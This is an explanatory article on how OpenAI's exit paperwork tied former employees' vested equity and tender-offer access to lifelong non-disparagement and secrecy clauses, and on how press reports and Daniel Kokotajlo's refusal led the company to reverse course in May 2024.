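# OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and its threats to former employees' vested equity

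## OpenAI, its employees' equity and its reasons for racing

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Until May 2024, it told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Those who signed also could not reveal that the promise existed. That month, the news site Vox published the paperwork, and OpenAI apologised and released most of its former staff from the promise.

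Many companies pay departing staff to keep quiet, but OpenAI's case drew more attention than most, partly because the company threatened vested equity that employees already thought of as theirs, and partly because of the technology it was building. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He and his colleagues had long argued that they should build the technology anyway, ahead of less careful rivals. Much of that argument depends on facts that only people inside the company can see.

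### From non-profit to capped profit

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2017 they had concluded that building AGI would cost more than donors would give. Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that the hardware alone would cost something under $10 billion, in an email that OpenAI published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). In a journal entry published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that Musk expected donors to "run to the hills" when they saw that number.

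In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the non-profit's board. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. Employees signed a statement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This structure was still in place in 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit with a stated public purpose), which the non-profit still controls.

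One aim of the 2019 change was to attract staff with "startup-like equity", which tied what they stood to gain to OpenAI's own profits. In June 2015, Altman had suggested to Musk that researchers get stakes in other startups instead, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out largely through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman.

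### Equity that staff had earned but could rarely sell

Vox reported that equity, a share in the company, often made up most of what OpenAI's employees expected to earn. Staff at technology firms earn their equity gradually, which is called vesting. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast conversation with the journalist who broke the story for Vox, McKenzie explained that the company usually grants all the equity at the start but keeps a right to buy most of it back, and that this right shrinks over time. On a very common schedule, nothing vests until the end of the first year (the "cliff"), when a quarter of the grant vests at once. The rest vests monthly over the next three years. OpenAI had such a cliff until December 2025, when it dropped it to compete for engineers, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025).

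People in the industry regard vested equity as their own. McKenzie compares it to "salary that has arrived in your bank account". That is a custom, though, and what a company can legally do with vested equity depends on the contracts, which few employees read closely.

OpenAI gave employees equity as profit participation units, or PPUs, which The Information described as "rights to future OpenAI profits". Piper told McKenzie that OpenAI treated PPUs in its pay agreements much as other technology companies treat shares, and that staff assumed vested units were theirs to keep.

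OpenAI is a private company, and in 2024 it had no plans to list on the stock market. Employees could not sell their PPUs to any buyer they liked. They could sell them only through tender offers, in which the company lines up buyers and lets current and former staff sell to them. CNBC, whose reporters saw internal documents, counted three tender offers by June 2024: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024.

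The value of an early employee's units roughly tripled in a year. The 2023 sale implied that OpenAI was worth about $27 billion. For the next sale, Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) gave a valuation of $80 billion or more, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gave $86 billion.

OpenAI set different terms for different sellers. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and that former employees typically had to wait some months longer. People who had left for competitors sold outside the tender, in separate deals with OpenAI or with investors it had approved. OpenAI said it kept them out because the law requires it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, and it did not want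 competitors' employees to read about its finances or its negotiations with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion in such matters.

Still, with sales capped at $2 million per tender offer, someone who left with $6 million in vested PPUs would need three offers to sell everything if the price stayed flat. In June 2024 OpenAI was aiming for roughly one offer a year, so that person would depend on the company to keep inviting them for about three years after leaving. By not inviting them, OpenAI could make their equity close to useless to them, at least for a while, without cancelling any of it.

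### Three contracts that are easy to confuse

Vox and others called OpenAI's exit paperwork an "NDA", short for non-disclosure agreement. This convenient label doesn't distinguish between promises that restrict quite different things.

In a *confidentiality agreement*, an employee promises not to reveal the company's non-public information. Employees usually sign one when they are hired, and the promise normally still applies after they leave. Brockman's template for OpenAI's first job offers, which he sent to Musk in November 2015, listed an agreement covering "Confidential Information" among the papers to sign.

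Departing employees sign a *general release*, giving up legal claims against the employer, such as claims of discrimination. An ordinary release does not restrict what they may say in public.

A *non-disparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements and opinions based entirely on public information.

A researcher who has left OpenAI might believe that it released a model before finishing the safety tests. If the test schedule is internal, the confidentiality agreement forbids the researcher from publishing it. They may still call the company careless or compare its published safety reports with its published promises. Signing a general release would prevent them from suing over how the company treated them, but not from criticising it. A non-disparagement clause would forbid the criticism too, except in reports the law protects. If the company later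 freed them from that clause, they could criticise it again but would still have to keep its secrets.

Employers often offer departing employees severance pay in exchange for silence. McKenzie's example is six months' salary for, among other things, not telling anyone about a layoff. Piper thinks these deals are bad for society but accepts that they are common, and she points out that a well-paid AI researcher can turn down the severance and find another job. OpenAI's departing employees, by contrast, stood to lose equity that had already vested unless they signed a general release containing a non-disparagement clause. In a later memo to former employees, seen by CNBC, the company acknowledged that it may have told them to sign "a general release agreement that included a non-disparagement provision" to keep their units.

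### The case for building it first

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He raised the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement".

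OpenAI published a version of this reasoning in its 2018 Charter, the statement of principles meant to guide the company until AGI arrived. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also acknowledged the danger that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

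To address that danger, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2019 the company said it would even merge with such an organisation, though its investors might get nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, mentions the promise again as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

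The newer principles, which Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026, omit the promise, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman did write that he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, and that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

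Nobody at OpenAI seems to have laid the whole argument out step by step. Pieced together from these documents, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not OpenAI does.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a lot of influence over how things turn out.
3. OpenAI would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. Its rivals are close enough that holding back would hand them the lead.
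5. OpenAI will keep the promises it has made to stop the race from becoming reckless.

The argument concludes that OpenAI should try to build AGI first. A critic would say it also needs to show that the harm from another well-funded competitor speeding everyone up does not outweigh the benefit of that competitor being careful. OpenAI expressed a related concern about a race in its Charter, but did not argue this point there.

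### What only insiders can check

Outsiders can argue from public evidence about whether AGI is inevitable and how much its first builder would control, but it is harder for them to judge how careful OpenAI is. Employees can see what the company's published reports may leave out, such as which tests a team dropped to meet a deadline and what happened to the person who objected. When Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". An outsider could have suspected this but would have had little evidence for it.

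The same goes for promises. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would give Leike's team 20 percent of its computing power, and the people who knew whether the team was getting it were the ones asking for the chips. The Charter's promise to stop competing is even harder to check, because almost every term in it requires a private judgement, such as whether a rival is "value-aligned" or whether its chances of success have passed one half. If those conditions had been met and OpenAI's leaders had kept competing, the evidence would be in internal forecasts and people's memories of meetings. Outsiders can still compare wording. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces how the company eventually dropped the word "safely". That is useful evidence of what OpenAI professes, but the race argument needs evidence of what it does.

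Employees have less of an advantage in judging how close the rivals are. Nobody at OpenAI can see inside Google, but employees can see what their own leaders believe about Google, and why. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for running a business, but a bad habit in someone who cites the nearness of competitors as a reason for taking risks with other people's safety. The following year Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 graphics chips, against OpenAI's 600. Such guesses fed into decisions about how fast to grow, and many of the emails became public only through a lawsuit seven or eight years later.

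Insiders also know when a company's public reasons differ from the ones its leaders give each other. In January 2016 Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". That March, a *Wired* fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In his draft answer, Brockman allowed that the policy might change, but he justified sharing research by its benefit to the world and did not mention recruitment. Both reasons may have been sincere.

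The non-profit's board was supposed to do some of this checking for the public. In November 2023 it fired Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with the board. He returned within days, and much of the board resigned. If the directors were right, even the people with legal control of the company had trouble getting an honest account of it, and outsiders were unlikely to do better.

Employees are still imperfect witnesses. Each sees only part of the company. Those who hold PPUs gain if it prospers, while some who leave join competitors or hold a grudge. The usual remedy is to hear from several witnesses and compare their accounts, which is difficult when the company asks everyone who leaves to promise not to disparage it.

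## How the exit agreement worked, 2017 to early 2024

When someone resigned from OpenAI in early 2024, the company sent them a letter confirming their last day, explaining what would happen to their health insurance and asking for their laptop and key card back. OpenAI also told them in the letter that to keep any vested units, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days."

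A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so this sentence probably alarmed few people. The contract that arrived next, headed "General Release", also included a promise not to criticise the company, in the fourteenth of its 25 numbered paragraphs (OpenAI, 2024). Vox published both documents in May 2024.

### What the employee promised

Much of the release was conventional. The employee gave up every claim against OpenAI that can legally be waived, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and whistleblowing. OpenAI gave up no claims against the employee. Any later dispute about the contract would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge or jury, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

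In paragraph 14, the employee promised not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone else. The promise also protected OpenAI's directors, staff, investors and lawyers, so a signer could not criticise Altman either. Defamation is already unlawful, but the clause also banned disparaging and derogatory statements, whether or not they were true. The promise had no end date, so it bound the employee for life.

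The clause covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A signer might argue that a sober article about safety testing was meant to inform people, not to do harm, but they would have to persuade the arbitrator and would probably have to pay OpenAI's legal fees if they failed. Signers could still obey court orders, give information to government agencies and use their rights under American labour law to act together with other workers. If a court or agency ordered them to speak, they had to tell OpenAI's human resources department promptly. These exceptions would not help someone who wanted to publish a critical blog post.

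Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever". They could tell only their spouse or partner, parents, children, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser, and they were liable if any of those people told anyone else. Vox wrote in its first report (reposted in part by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024) that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it". Read literally, the clause covers the agreement's terms but not the fact of having signed it. This makes little difference in practice, because a signer who explained why they would not comment on OpenAI would be revealing a term.

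If a former safety researcher didn't answer a journalist's question about OpenAI's latest model, outsiders could not tell whether the researcher had no complaints, disliked talking to the press, or had signed the release. They might well assume that there was nothing to complain about. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem about former employees who had gone on to work in AI policy or to test AI companies' models.

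Paragraph 14 also contained a non-interference clause, a promise "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with current or prospective employees", suppliers, investors and several other groups. The LessWrong post took this to rule out anything that might make the company less valuable, presumably including support for many regulations. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements, called that a wild misinterpretation and thought OpenAI meant only to stop people from stealing its business relationships. The writers replied that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts or damages a business, but added that they were not lawyers and might be wrong.

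Hilton's reading fits the text better, since the sentence concerns relationships with particular groups, not the company's value. But prospective employees are one of those groups, so a signer who told a friend not to take a job at OpenAI might have wondered whether the sentence covered that.

Non-solicitation clauses usually forbid people to recruit their former colleagues. In paragraph 11, OpenAI referred to the "non-competition, and non-solicitation obligations set forth in this Agreement", but this version of the contract contained neither. Its lawyers may have left the phrase in from a longer template, or thought the non-interference clause covered those obligations. OpenAI used more than one version of its exit papers, and Vox published three. Beth Barnes, who signed a release and later became head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's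 notice to her also mentioned a non-solicitation provision.

OpenAI also restated the confidentiality agreement that the employee had signed on joining, and it defined "proprietary information" very broadly, with examples including "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". A former employee would struggle to write anything informative about how the company handles safety without touching on its practices or philosophy.

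Under paragraph 11, anyone who broke these promises faced "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If a critical article reduced the value of an $80 billion company by 0.1%, the loss would be $80 million. OpenAI would have had trouble proving that one article caused such a loss, but few people would want to take the risk.

OpenAI could also take back anything it had given the employee under the agreement, including equity. Someone who signed and then publicly criticized the company three years later could therefore, in principle, lose any units they had not yet sold.

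### Paying people with their own equity

Contract law requires each side to give something, called consideration, in return for the other's promise. The only consideration OpenAI listed in paragraph 1 was that the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered no severance pay or new equity. Piper wrote in Vox that when she read this, she knew OpenAI "had crossed a line many in tech consider close to sacred".

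OpenAI could argue that it gave departing employees something in return for their promise not to criticise it, because it let them keep their vested units. The papers under which it had granted the units already required a release from anyone who left. On this view, the units were never fully the employee's, and OpenAI was agreeing not to cancel them. It still seems odd to count letting people keep their own property as giving them something.

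According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's exit agreements had included lifelong restrictions since at least 2017, when it was still a non-profit. A former employee from that year commented that they had no equity, so their agreement didn't threaten to take it. The threat applied to people who left after OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019 and started granting units.

Those who left in 2017 or 2018 had less reason to sign, but their promise lasted just as long. Piper told McKenzie that these former employees were in a difficult position because they had agreed never to criticise a tiny non-profit that had since "changed really dramatically". Some people who left never signed such an agreement. One said they had left before the one-year cliff, with no vested units, and had never been under a non-disparagement agreement.

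### Sixty days on paper, seven in practice

OpenAI's letter gave former employees 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the release became "null and void" if they did not sign it within seven days.

When employees asked for more time to see a lawyer, OpenAI resisted. That spring, one asked for another week, and OpenAI replied, "The General Release and Separation Agreement requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

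Someone who let the release expire without signing it would still have had more than seven weeks of the 60 days left. But they needed a release OpenAI would accept, and OpenAI had written the only one available. Few people would have known whether the company would send it again. In the same document, OpenAI had them confirm that they were signing "without any duress or undue influence", and that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

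Piper read many of the emails between departing employees and human resources staff. She told McKenzie that the company often suggested talking by phone instead. Some employees insisted on email, listed the terms they objected to and offered to sign a version without them. Their email exchanges later helped expose the practice.

McKenzie had some sympathy for the human resources staff, who in most companies are junior people following instructions that someone above them wrote. That seems fair, but whoever wrote the instructions at OpenAI gave departing employees only seven days to make a decision that could involve millions of dollars.

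### What OpenAI could do with the units

OpenAI managed its employees' equity through a holding company called Aestas. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, shows why employees took the threats seriously.

Employees with units were "members" of Aestas. When they left, OpenAI reclassified them as "Withdrawn Members", the term used in the exit letter. They kept their claim on future profits but had no vote and no right to see the company's books. Once a year they could pay an accounting firm to check whether they had received everything OpenAI owed them, but the firm could tell them only yes or no.

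If a Withdrawn Member did not deliver a release within 60 days, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" as of the day they left, and they would have to return any profits they had received since then. The agreement called for "a general release of claims" and did not mention criticism, but it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

OpenAI could base its demand for silence only on that phrase. Under the agreement, the release could not reduce certain rights, such as the right to bring claims over things OpenAI did after the person left, but freedom to criticise was not one of them. An employee who read the agreement carefully on joining would have learned that they would one day have to give up legal claims, but would have had no particular reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

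OpenAI could also cancel the units of people it removed as members. Vox reported that it could do this to any employee it terminated, but the agreement is somewhat narrower. OpenAI could make someone withdraw because they had stopped working there, but it needed a further ground to cancel their units. Some of the grounds were technical, such as too many people having a stake in one member's units. A much broader one applied if OpenAI decided in good faith that keeping the person on as a member would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company or its Affiliates". A company that wanted to punish a prominent critic might try to use that wording. Leaking confidential information was a ground for removal but did not, by itself, allow OpenAI to cancel the leaker's units.

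Another clause let OpenAI buy out any former employee "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to the units' fair market value. Former employees worried about what "fair market value" meant, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Each time they received units, they had to send the tax authorities a document giving the grant's fair market value as $0. They asked OpenAI whether this meant it could take their units for nothing.

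OpenAI told CNBC that it had never made anyone sell at $0. It would have struggled to justify doing so, because the tax document concerned the value of a new grant, while the buyout clause concerned what the units were worth when the company bought them. Even at a fair price, someone OpenAI bought out in spring 2023 would have missed the near-tripling in value that followed.

OpenAI also controlled every ordinary way of turning units into money. Employees could not transfer them without its consent. OpenAI chose the timing and price of tender offers, the number of units, and "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". Barnes, who managed to sell in 2023, recalled that OpenAI had not allowed her to donate her equity or give it to another employee. The company sometimes ran "donation rounds", which let staff give units to charity and get a tax benefit, but according to messages CNBC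 saw, it would probably offer these only to current employees.

Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that it was unwise to treat former employees as opponents, because every employee eventually leaves.

### From cancellation to exclusion

Vox described one employee who refused to sign the first papers OpenAI sent him and consulted a lawyer. The company then sent new papers in which it no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged. He called the company's powers over him its "legal retaliation toolbox".

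Vox pointed out that OpenAI could make someone's equity depend on signing the exit agreement and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Excluding former employees from tender offers was in some ways a better threat for OpenAI than cancelling their equity. Cancelling millions of dollars of vested equity would have given a former employee an obvious reason to sue and a definite loss to show the court. Leaving someone out of a tender offer would be quieter, and the company could always let them into the next one if they cooperated. Exit papers seen by CNBC allowed people to take part only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so even a person who had signed could not be sure of being able to sell.

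When Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The reply didn't address what happened to people who refused to sign. A few weeks later, OpenAI addressed this more directly, telling CNBC that it had offered "all eligible current and former employees" the chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. But OpenAI decided who was eligible, and had told at least one person that he would not be. Even at the same price, former employees faced a lower limit than current employees on how much they could sell.

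Neither Vox nor CNBC reported a case in which OpenAI cancelled someone's vested units or shut them out for refusing to sign. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. But a person deciding whether to sign in the spring of 2024 could not have known whether OpenAI would do either to them.

### What refusing might have cost

An invented example gives a sense of the choice. Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with $1.7 million in vested units and $0.3 million in savings. They think that if they refuse to sign, there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI will cancel the units. If it doesn't, they think there is an 80 percent chance that it will exclude them from every tender offer, which for simplicity would make the units worthless. The expected cost of refusing is:

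(0.5 × $1.7 million) + (0.5 × 0.8 × $1.7 million) = $0.85 million + $0.68 million = $1.53 million

The engineer has only a one in ten chance of getting any money for the units. Suppose their lawyer persuades OpenAI to drop the threat of cancellation but not the threat of exclusion. Refusing to sign still costs the engineer 0.8 × $1.7 million, or $1.36 million. The threat of cancellation was the company's most shocking one, but its removal leaves the engineer only $170,000 better off in expectation.

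Assuming that exclusion makes units worthless overstates the loss, because OpenAI might go public or relent. If excluded units kept 30 percent of their value, refusing to sign would cost the engineer about $1.33 million with both threats in place and $0.95 million with exclusion alone. Dropping the cancellation threat would then help more than if excluded units were worthless, but the engineer would still expect to lose nearly half of everything they own.

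The probabilities matter more. Someone who suspected a bluff might put the chance of cancellation at 5 percent and the chance of exclusion, if OpenAI didn't cancel, at 10 percent. If excluded units were worthless, refusing would still have an expected cost of about $247,000, or most of their savings.

The engineer would lose no money by signing, as long as they kept quiet. Refusing would preserve their right to criticise OpenAI, but they would bear the financial cost themselves, while most of the benefit of any criticism would go to other people. Many engineers would also fear losing 85 percent of their wealth more than these averages suggest.

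### Why people signed

Most departing employees signed, according to Vox. The LessWrong post gives an incomplete list of former staff and estimates that over 500 people might have signed.

Fear of losing money was not the only reason. Barnes wrote that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not cover true or reasonable criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue over that. To the extent that the agreement affected her, it was mostly because she wanted AI companies to trust her to keep her word and protect confidential information. Hilton thought some people might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

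It is hard to tell from these accounts how much criticism the equity threat itself prevented, because some people would have signed without it and some who signed had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. The effect of the secrecy clause is clearer, since former employees could not warn colleagues still at the company about the terms they would face when they left. Piper had heard rumours for years that OpenAI made people sign a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, but until she started investigating in 2024, she did not know that it was threatening their vested equity to get the signatures.

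## One refusal, the Vox reports and the company's reversal, April to June 2024

### The researcher who did not sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in April 2024 after, as he put it, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and declined to sign the general release. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still applied, but he made no new promises when he left.

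Kokotajlo was giving up the money so that he could criticise the company later. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that the thought of media attention scared him a bit.

He found the equity hard to value, but guessed that it made up about 85% of what his family owned. TIME put its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 left without it.

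When he refused, Kokotajlo believed he was losing this money, but in May 2024, after OpenAI had backed down, he confirmed that he still had his vested equity. Later accounts often leave this unclear. In July 2026 the podcast host Steven Bartlett (2026), in *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*, introduced him as someone who "walked away from $2 million". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours more accurately described him as "risking giving up millions of dollars".

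In an April 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Kokotajlo that OpenAI's threat looked in retrospect like an obvious bluff, and asked why he had been the first to call it. Kokotajlo thought some people never noticed what they were agreeing to. Friends of his had signed on their last day without reading the whole document. The warning about their equity was near the top, and the ban on criticism was a couple of pages later. Others may have noticed the ban but assumed it was standard. Kokotajlo didn't know whether it was, and he and his wife talked to friends and took legal advice before deciding.

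They found one argument for signing very powerful, which was that OpenAI would surely never sue a former employee over a critical blog post, so Kokotajlo could sign, keep the money and write the post anyway. He imagined that many people had accepted this argument.

That argument is a good one for someone who doesn't mind breaking a contract, but Kokotajlo minded a lot. He told Patel he had been afraid throughout, most of all of accidentally breaking the law. Barnes, the former employee who went on to METR, had similarly wanted a reputation for abiding by what she signed. A lifelong ban on criticism has the most effect on people like them, whom outsiders would have had good reason to trust.

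Kokotajlo was also in a better position to refuse than many of his colleagues. Two years at OpenAI had left his family comfortable without the equity. He thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, so he wondered how much he would care about extra money afterwards.

Patel said at one point that nobody had refused before Kokotajlo, but later mentioned that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had refused a little earlier. He had been at the company for less than a year and had no vested equity, so OpenAI offered to let some of his equity vest if he signed. He refused and, Kokotajlo believed, lost that equity, though neither Kokotajlo nor Patel was certain. The offer was closer to ordinary severance, since it was for something Aschenbrenner didn't already have.

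*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that two people who left before Kokotajlo said they had never signed the agreement: Remco Zwetsloot, who left in 2018, and Geoffrey Irving, who later became research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Piper believed that OpenAI had not offered it to Irving. Kokotajlo may still have been the first to refuse with vested equity at stake, and he was unusual in talking about it publicly.

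### 13 to 18 May: two resignations, a report and an apology

On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day Sutskever, who led the "superalignment" team with Leike, announced that he was leaving. The team worked on long-term AI risks. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike announced his own departure with only the words "I resigned."

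For several days people speculated that the company had forced the two men out, or that they were protesting against some secret project. Former employees, who might have known, said almost nothing.

On Friday 17 May, Leike gave his reasons for leaving in his posts about safety and "shiny products". The same day, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why so few others had spoken. She had seen the exit agreement and described its terms. She also named Kokotajlo, who had already said publicly that he gave up his equity to avoid signing.

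OpenAI did not comment before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

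OpenAI's statement about the past could have been true. Its exit letter gave people 60 days to sign, so if Kokotajlo left in mid-April, his deadline would not have passed until mid-June. On 17 May the company could truthfully say that it hadn't cancelled his units, whatever it intended to do a month later. But its promise about the future contradicted the exit letters it had been sending that spring, so anyone who had received one would reasonably have called the promise a change.

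Altman apologised on X the next day, 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and said it would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". He took responsibility, called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Documents that Vox published four days later cast doubt on his claim that he had not known.

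He added that his team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who had signed an old agreement and was worried about it could contact him.

Altman apologised for the threat to people's equity, but he did not release anyone from the promise of silence that OpenAI had obtained with that threat, and he did not mention tender offers. A signer who wanted to be free to criticise the company would have had to approach its chief executive, who was one of the people the clause protected from criticism. Signers might understandably have been reluctant to do that, particularly if they still hoped to sell their units. Altman's offer of help also covered only people who had signed, which left out Kokotajlo.

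### Pressure from current staff

Vox reported, citing sources inside the company, that its first article had caused a "firestorm" there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) cited an unnamed person who said that some employees bristled at the link between the agreements and their shares.

Kokotajlo gave his former colleagues much of the credit for the company's reversal. He told Patel that he had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who worry about AI safety. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to support him and make the company change its policies, and called this "kind of like a spiritual experience". But he had already left, so he was not well placed to see what changed the executives' minds, and the press coverage must have mattered too.

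Still, there are good reasons to think that the staff's anger mattered. Every employee with units could expect to receive the same papers one day. Employees also knew that they could move the company by acting together. Hetzner (2024) recalled in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Altman had returned as chief executive six months earlier after employees threatened to leave en masse. And because OpenAI paid people largely in equity, if its engineers stopped believing that vested units were theirs, it would have to pay them more in some other form or lose some of them to competitors.

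Some employees stayed angry even after the reversal. In early June, around the time that Kokotajlo and other insiders published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI, an employee who had just resigned posted a message, which CNBC saw, in one of OpenAI's main Slack channels. He wrote that the news about the exit papers had "shocked and angered" him, and that after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken". He tagged Altman and asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at "the much more basic task" of not threatening departing employees.

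### 22 to 24 May: the documents and the release

On Wednesday 22 May Vox published its second report, with the exit papers and the company agreement that Altman had signed. By that evening OpenAI had given Vox a much fuller statement than Altman's apology. OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and would notify them. It promised never to take away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", and said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

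Piper called this a huge step forward from the apology. Five days after her first article, OpenAI had committed to specific changes, and former employees would no longer have to ask Altman individually to release them from their agreements.

OpenAI sent the messages on Thursday 23 May. In one that Bloomberg reviewed, it told a former employee that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also informed its current staff.

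On 24 May Jacob Hilton posted that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI a little over a year earlier, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Hetzner reproduced the post in *Fortune*.

### What OpenAI released people from

Former employees soon compared their messages in the comments on the LessWrong post, and found that OpenAI had not told everyone the same thing.

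In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the whole agreement, presumably including the secrecy clause. But it is only a statement of intent, which the company could change, especially under new leaders or lawyers.

A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received a different version, in which OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". This is firmer because OpenAI was giving up its rights instead of describing its plans, but it covers only those two promises, not the secrecy clause.

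The 2017 employee thought the wording depended on whether people had left before or after OpenAI started granting equity. That may be roughly right, but Barnes, who had held equity, doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI told her that it would release her from the same two promises in her general release, and that it "does not intend to enforce" those provisions in other documents she had signed.

Barnes also wondered whether an informal email could have any legal effect. Under paragraph 19 of the general release, the agreement "may only be amended or modified by a writing signed by the Parties", and an email from the company lacks the employee's signature.

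This is probably less of a problem than it looks. In the same paragraph, OpenAI dealt separately with waivers, where one side gives up a right under the contract, and did not say that a waiver needs both signatures. A former employee could argue that the email was a waiver, and also that OpenAI could not tell people they were free to criticise it and then sue them for doing so. An arbitrator might well agree, but someone with millions of dollars in unsold units might not want to take the risk.

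Under paragraph 19, waiving one part of the agreement does not waive any other part unless the waiver expressly says so. On that reading, people who got the narrower message, in which OpenAI released them only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation promises, still had to keep the agreement's terms secret.

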